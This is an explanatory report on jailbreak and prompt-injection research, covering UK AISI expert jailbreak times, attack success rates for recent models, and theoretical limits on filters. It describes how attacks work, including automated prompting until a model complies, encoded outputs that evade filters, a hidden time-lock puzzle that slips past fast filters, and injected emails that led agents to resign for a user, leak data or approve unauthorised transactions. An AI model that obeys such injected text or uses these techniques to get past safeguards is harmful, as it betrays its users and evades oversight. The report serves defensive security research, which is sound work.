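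The gap between open-weight and closed models is clearer for jailbreaks than for prompt injection. According to a summary of *State of Jailbreaks*, open-weight models are 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, whose users can't remove the safeguards. Prompt injections come from outsiders, and an agent's owner has no reason to remove safeguards to help them.

### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

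UK AISI records how long its staff need to find a universal jailbreak. The table lists results from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), *State of Jailbreaks* and its 2026 test of GPT-5.5.

| Model | Forbidden subject | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model of 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| A leading model released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
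| One model, tested on two subjects | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber attacks | 6 hours |

The rise from 10 minutes to over seven hours is about fortyfold, but it compares only two models. An attack that was already public worked on the first model, while the second required a new one. UK AISI chose biological misuse as its example because developers defend heavily against it. Among recent models from different developers, *State of Jailbreaks* gives times from about 30 minutes to five hours.

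In spring 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

The six-hour figure and the seven-hour figure from 2025 cover different subjects, so the small difference doesn't show a decline. Six hours would be a large improvement if cyber requests were among those that took ten minutes in 2025, but the earlier result doesn't list the categories. By late October 2026, UK AISI had not published a second Trends Report that might settle the question.

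Expert hours are also an imperfect measure of how long a real attack would take, because UK AISI's testers have help that criminals lack. For one round of biological testing, OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the private reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that they could test others separately. An outsider would probably need longer, and UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer.

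However, counting hours of human work leaves out the work done by machines. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI's team using a program that sent thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed model until it complied. As such programs improve, the time an expert needs could fall even if models stay the same. UK AISI says its own attacks have become more sophisticated whenever the defences improved. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, anyone they share it with can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

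UK AISI attributes the gains more to companies' investment in classifiers, safety training and finding jailbreaks themselves than to models becoming more intelligent. Using results from a competition it ran with Gray Swan, it compared models' scores on a test of graduate-level science with their resistance to attack. The R² was 0.097, so the test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

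Results for single attempts are less steady. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three Claude models on the two kinds of jailbreak tried on all three. The success rate per attempt fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest. Fable 5.1 also seems to take less effort to jailbreak than Fable 5. A persuasive message sent once, with no feedback or revision, succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1, where it worked almost as often as a much more elaborate search.

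OpenAI reports faster progress. It says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That would mean about a fifth as many failures. But the system card says that the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests were designed to beat earlier models, and this makes those models look worse. If a tester collected only prompts that had fooled Sol, any other model would probably fail on fewer of them, even if it had just as many weaknesses of its own.

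### What could explain the falls?

Easier tests can't fully explain the falls in attack success rates, because different groups have found them with different attacks, and Gray Swan's larger test seems to have become harder. But fixed attacks become easier to resist as developers learn about them and train against them. The original injections in BrowseSafe++ succeeded on no more than 4% of tasks against any of the seven models, but adapting them raised the rate above 90% for four of the models.

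That also fits attack memorization, as do OpenAI's figures for Astra. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect injections, which uses its attacking model GPT-Red, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. On Gray Swan's test, the failure rate over 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The failure rate per attempt would have fallen about 3.5-fold if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed. OpenAI continued to train Astra against an automated attacker of the GPT-Red kind, so it is unsurprising that the model did best on a test of that kind.

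Memorization can't explain all of Astra's improvement. Attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training wrote half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests. In a separate test, held-out attackers could talk to the model over several turns and change their approach. OpenAI says Astra improved there too, so some of what it learned in training seems to carry over to unfamiliar attackers. These are OpenAI's own tests, though, and OpenAI decides how different a held-out attacker has to be from the ones used in training.

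Stronger classifiers explain some results better than others. Safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%, a larger proportional fall than from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test. A developer that tested its old model without safeguards and its new one with them could therefore report an improvement that large even if the new model itself were no more resistant. For jailbreaks, UK AISI attributes much of the improvement to classifiers. But OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks without its production safeguards, so classifiers can't explain the improvement there.

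Models may also have become more careful about their actions, regardless of who requests them. OpenAI trained Astra to take care over consequential actions and to follow a policy on when to ask for confirmation, then tested it in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Without the confirmation policy, unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.8% for Astra, and data leaks fell from 14.1% to 4.3%. A model this cautious would resist many injections without having to identify who wrote them.

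BrowseSafe++ gives some support to this explanation. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were much better at resisting attacks that tried to change something in an application than attacks that only tried to change their answer. If this resistance came only from identifying the instructions as web page text, both kinds of attack should have failed. However, changing an answer may sometimes require only false information, and a model can rely on a false statement from a web page even when it correctly identifies its source.

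A low attack success rate can even come from the model's lack of ability. In DTap, attacks succeeded 30.9% of the time against gpt-oss-120b, about half the rate for GPT-5.4. DTap attributes the lower rate to gpt-oss-120b's limited context, which made it miss the injected text. An upgrade that let the model read more of each page could make it both more useful and easier to attack.

### Is role tracking improving?

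Nobody seems to have measured role tracking repeatedly to see whether newer models perceive roles better. Ye and colleagues measured four open models once, and the companies that run closed models have not published role-probe results for successive versions. So although better role perception may explain the falls in attack success, there is little direct evidence for it.

Some existing results come close. In OpenAI's recurring test of whether users can override higher-ranking instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks, but a model could pass by detecting that they are attacks. In another test, messages planted on a simulated message board urged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI repeatedly revised that test to provoke bad behaviour, and a model that treated the messages as suspicious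 would score as well as one that treated them as having no authority.

Laddha and colleagues compared open models without using attacks and found that Qwen 3.5 followed the operator's policy somewhat more often than Qwen 3. That suggests modest progress in one model family, but a model may follow an instruction because of the instruction's position rather than its role.

A useful series would track *D* across releases, where *D* is the difference between how often a model follows an instruction in a user message and how often it follows the same instruction in a tool result. Developers could measure *D* on closed models without revealing anything about their internals. They could also run role probes on each release and publish the scores. Outsiders could already do both for open models, starting with old versions whose weights are still available, to find out what has changed since 2025.

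## Can prompt injection and jailbreaks be eliminated in principle?

Prompt injection and jailbreaks probably can't be eliminated in a general-purpose model, but nobody has proved this for deployed systems. The published proofs cover idealised models, specially built ones, or filters that see only part of the conversation. Developers can already guarantee some properties of restricted systems, such as which actions an agent can take. The hardest cases arise when an agent should follow a document's instructions only if some claim in it is true. An agent that can't check the claim must either risk being deceived or refuse honest requests.

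### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Suppose a community garden's website has a form for finding a member by surname, and a badly written program pastes whatever the visitor types into the middle of a database command. A visitor who types commands instead of a surname can make the database run them, and perhaps copy or change every record.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program gives the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The database never treats the surname as part of the command. David C says these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, because years of breaches led to safer defaults.

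A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, so in David C's view, developers who mark untrusted text or train models to ignore it are adding a distinction that the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed in the way SQL injection was. His argument explains why the remedy for SQL injection isn't available here, but it doesn't rule out a different one, since models can learn distinctions that nobody built into them.

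*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove the stronger conclusion that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process instructions and data together without enforced separation. The proof has three parts: the model can't reliably recover where text came from, untrusted text enters the computation that controls the model's behaviour, and finite training can't certify that the model will treat every rewording of an attack alike. The last part is weaker than it may sound, because a model might still resist every rewording without that certification. The proof also doesn't rule out perfect prevention in an architecture that enforces separation.

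David C suggests treating a model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes indirect injection in the same terms. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks a language model will always be confusable. He therefore favours a rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, while the garden's agent is reading a stranger's email, it should be able to do only what the committee would let the stranger do.

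### The comparison with scams

OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The company aims instead to make attacks harder and more expensive.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a scam-like attack in which an email posed as a follow-up to a meeting about staff changes and claimed that the user's assistant had full authorisation to process employee records. The attack worked in 50% of tests with one particular user request. OpenAI argues that a filter screening such an email has to detect a lie, often without the facts that would expose it.

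Companies already manage this problem with human staff. A customer service worker may believe a false story about a missing refund, so the company's software limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the controls that a person in the same job would need.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing prompt injection with scams on people. Companies can educate people about scams, but only OpenAI can repair its model, so the article argues that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. The comparison also fits some attacks poorly. OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email that made an agent resign on the user's behalf when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. A competent human assistant would be very unlikely to make that mistake, so human fallibility is no reason to think models must make it.

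An attacker who finds a message that fools one copy of a model can send it to many other copies, while a trick that fools one employee may not fool the next. So a model could suffer more successful attacks than a person even if it resisted scams equally well.

### Behaviours that are rare but possible

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied whether training can protect a model if it makes bad behaviour rare without removing it. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved source of text, P<sub>−</sub>, and a well-behaved one, P<sub>+</sub>:

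P = α P<sub>−</sub> + (1 − α) P<sub>+</sub>

The weight α is the bad source's share before anyone enters a prompt. After a prompt *s*, its share becomes

α P<sub>−</sub>(*s*) / [α P<sub>−</sub>(*s*) + (1 − α) P<sub>+</sub>(*s*)]

A prompt that the bad source is much more likely to produce than the good one therefore shifts the model towards bad behaviour. Let β be the minimum average amount by which each sentence from the bad source raises the logarithm of P<sub>−</sub>(*s*)/P<sub>+</sub>(*s*). Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1 and assume that the bad source never averages above some negative score γ. They prove that a prompt exists which brings the model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

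(1/β) (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

If α is one in a trillion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives a length of about three sentences. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer would add only 0.7 of a sentence, because the length depends on the logarithm of α. Choosing the best-behaved of *n* replies from the model adds only (log *n*)/β sentences.

The researchers tested this on Llama 2 13B Chat with behaviours such as being disagreeable. Nobody can extract the bad source from a real model, so the researchers took their prompts from a copy fine-tuned to behave badly. Given these prompts, the original model began to behave badly after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted.

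Besides a non-zero chance of bad behaviour, the proof requires the bad source to stay bad after every possible prompt and the two sources to remain distinguishable however long the text becomes. Real models may not divide into two sources that meet these conditions. The theorem also concerns only the next sentence, and a disagreeable sentence is much easier to produce than a long and accurate set of technical instructions. The theorem doesn't cover a separate classifier that can block the prompt or refuse every reply.

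In prompt injection, the attacker usually controls only part of the input. Under further assumptions, the theorem extends to a model that already has a protective prompt. The length at which a successful attack is guaranteed to exist then grows roughly in proportion to the length of that prompt. Limiting the length of untrusted text could therefore help in theory, but it would prevent the agent from reading long documents.

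### Filters that read only the answer

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a perfect output filter would have to block a forbidden text and any encrypted copy that the user can decrypt. But the filter has no information about which codes a user can reverse.

Suppose a filter forbids one text and permits another of similar length. Some code turns the first into the second, so the permitted text could be an encoded version of the forbidden one. To be certain of blocking the forbidden text, the filter would have to block the permitted one too. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so the filter must allow everything or nothing.

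The proof assumes that the model can and will apply any encoding a user describes. A model that refuses the request or doesn't know the forbidden information won't output that information in encoded form. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the result doesn't apply to a filter that considers input and output together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

Such a filter faces another limit if the input contains a program. By Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour belongs to a permitted set. The researchers note that this doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. A filter could also avoid dangerous mistakes of this kind by refusing every program it can't verify, but it would then block many harmless programs.

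In the worst case that Glukhov and colleagues describe, a filter allows only two replies, and the user recovers a forbidden text one bit at a time in separate conversations. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 conversations. The attack defeats any guarantee based on checking each reply alone, but a company that monitored accounts or limited their use would have many chances to notice it.

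The researchers think these attacks could be eliminated in very restricted systems. A developer could approve a fixed set of inputs and outputs and check every combination, but the model would then work like a large lookup table. The researchers also recommend access controls, which limit what untrusted inputs can affect regardless of their content.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Filters usually have to be faster than the model they protect, or they would cost too much to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker can exploit this difference in speed in some models. The main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

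Solving a tiny time-lock puzzle might mean starting with 2 and squaring it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, which gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can compute 2<sup>4</sup> directly instead. With large enough numbers, cryptographers assume that anyone without the factors must do the squarings one after another.

In the proof, an attack works as follows:

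1. The attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request.
2. The attacker hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt.
3. The filter can't distinguish this prompt from ordinary ones in the time it has.
4. The model recovers the puzzle, solves it, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The researchers built this theoretical model to do the last step. An ordinary model doesn't search its prompts for hidden puzzles, and if an attacker told it to, the filter could read that instruction. The theorem therefore rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but doesn't show that such attacks exist against any current one. The result is most worrying for people who have to use a model from a developer they don't trust, since that developer could build in a hidden channel.

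Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived but warn against dismissing it for that reason. They cite a 2016 attack on the blockchain platform Ethereum, in which a seemingly contrived weakness allowed the theft of more than $60 million.

They also prove that output filters can fail, even when the filter runs for longer than the model. In this case, whether an output is harmful depends on information hidden in a puzzle, so no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones. Such an output could resemble a complicated business plan whose consequences are hard to foresee, more than instructions for a known weapon, which a reader has to recognise in order to use.

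Both proofs concern filters outside the model. Anthropic's probe reads the model's activations, so the result for prompt filters doesn't cover it, though that doesn't make the probe reliable. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) covers a different kind of outside defence, one that rewrites unsafe prompts and leaves safe ones unchanged. If certain continuity assumptions hold, such a defence must let some borderline prompts through unaltered. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that refuses those prompts instead of rewriting them.

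### How much could better roles fix?

Ye and colleagues, quoted in Schneier's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026), say that defending against injection will remain an endless game of "whack-a-mole" unless models truly perceive roles. The harness can mark every token according to where its text came from, as in *Instructional Segment Embedding*. A model that reliably used these marks would resist fake user commands and forged reasoning.

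Training alone can't guarantee that a model will use the marks. A guarantee would need an architecture in which tool text can't affect the choice of action, which would prevent the agent from doing much of its job. *ARGUS* (2026) calls a task context-dependent if the correct next action depends on what the agent reads along the way. For example, an agent booking a visit to a garden centre has to let the opening hours on a web page affect the booking.

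Designs such as CaMeL get a security guarantee by fixing the possible actions in advance, so they struggle with context-dependent tasks. Simpler restrictions can fail if developers choose them badly. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who said that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier because the attacker needed only commands already on the list, and that in other cases the agent's output had changed the boundaries of its own sandbox. A guarantee has to cover what the permitted actions can do, and the agent must not be able to change the restrictions.

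### Documents that should give instructions

An instruction in outside data isn't always an injection. It may be in a README file that a coding agent should follow. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that a user has asked an agent to follow.

Suppose the garden's treasurer asks the agent to order compost by following the instructions on a supplier's order form, and to pay any deposit. The form contains four instructions:

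| Instruction on the form | Should the agent follow it? |
|---|---|
| Quote the garden's customer number | Yes, this is a normal part of ordering |
| Give the delivery address | Yes, the supplier needs it |
| Attach the membership list to get a discount | No, the request for compost doesn't cover members' details |
| Pay the deposit into the supplier's new bank account | Only if the supplier really has changed its account |

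All four come from the same document in the same role, so even perfect role perception wouldn't distinguish them. The agent can reject the third by considering what the treasurer authorised. To judge the fourth, it needs a fact that it can't get from the form.

A fraudster could alter the account number and leave a form that looks exactly like an honest one. The agent would receive the same input in both cases, so it would pay with the same probability, *q*. Training can change *q*, but it can't make the agent pay only the honest supplier. To do that, the agent needs evidence the fraudster doesn't control, such as confirmation by phone on a number the treasurer already has.

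In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make a more general argument of this kind. They judge an action by who requested it, who receives the result, whose information it involves, what kind of information or action it is, and under what authority it happens. An attacker can lie about any of these to make an inappropriate action seem appropriate. A fixed policy that rejects all such claims will also reject true ones. They present this as an informal argument, not a proof, and it assumes the agent can't check the claims.

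They also used 4,200 pairs of work emails to test how well models respect the limits of a user's request. In one pair, an email about a contract either said that an automatic reply confirming receipt would be fine or claimed that the company had already authorised one. The agent should reply if the user asked it to confirm receipt, but not if the user asked only for a summary.

| Model | Replies sent when the user wanted only a summary or similar | Replies sent when the user allowed them |
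|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50–54% | 97–98% |
| The same model with SecAlign training | 85–88% | nearly 100% |

Training against injections made this problem worse. The figures show that resisting typical injections is a different skill from working out what the user has authorised. They don't measure dangerous attacks, because an unnecessary acknowledgement does little harm and the system prompt allowed some actions based on company policy. In another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, permission for one part of a message carried over to another part in up to 65% of cases, as if the garden's agent had sent the membership list along with the order.

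Whether prompt injection can be eliminated therefore depends partly on how we define it. If the term covers only text that gains authority because a model mistakes its role, better architecture might eliminate it. If it also covers every false statement that leads an agent to act wrongly, eliminating it would require an agent that nobody could deceive.

The same difficulty arises in preventing jailbreaks when requests are dual-use, because a model can't distinguish a defender from an attacker if both send it the same text.

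### What each argument leaves open

A guarantee means that a specified failure can't happen as long as the guarantee's assumptions hold. A bounded risk means that attacks may succeed, but something outside the model, such as a cap on refunds, limits the damage. A low attack success rate in tests is neither, because a new attack could raise it.

| Argument | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The SQL comparison (David C) | A guarantee about the actions that surrounding software permits, and a bounded risk if the model has few privileges |
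| The comparison with scams (OpenAI) | A bounded risk, through limits like those on human staff |
| Rare bad behaviour (Wolf and colleagues) | Neither from training alone if it leaves the bad source in place, though outside controls could bound the risk |
| Disguised outputs (Glukhov and colleagues) | A guarantee for a small set of approved inputs and outputs, and otherwise a bounded risk if access controls limit what outputs can affect |
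| Weak filters (Ball and colleagues) | Neither from a fast outside filter that has to work for every possible model, but possibly a guarantee for a particular model |
| Authority that depends on context (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian) | A guarantee where software can verify the permission and the facts, and a bounded risk where it can't but can limit the loss |

To protect the garden's deposit, the committee might guarantee that the agent pays only accounts the treasurer has confirmed. If that is too slow, it could let the agent pay new accounts up to £50 a month in total, so a convincing forgery could cost no more than that. The harm from a jailbreak that reveals how to make a weapon has no comparable cap, because the company can't limit what someone does with the answer.
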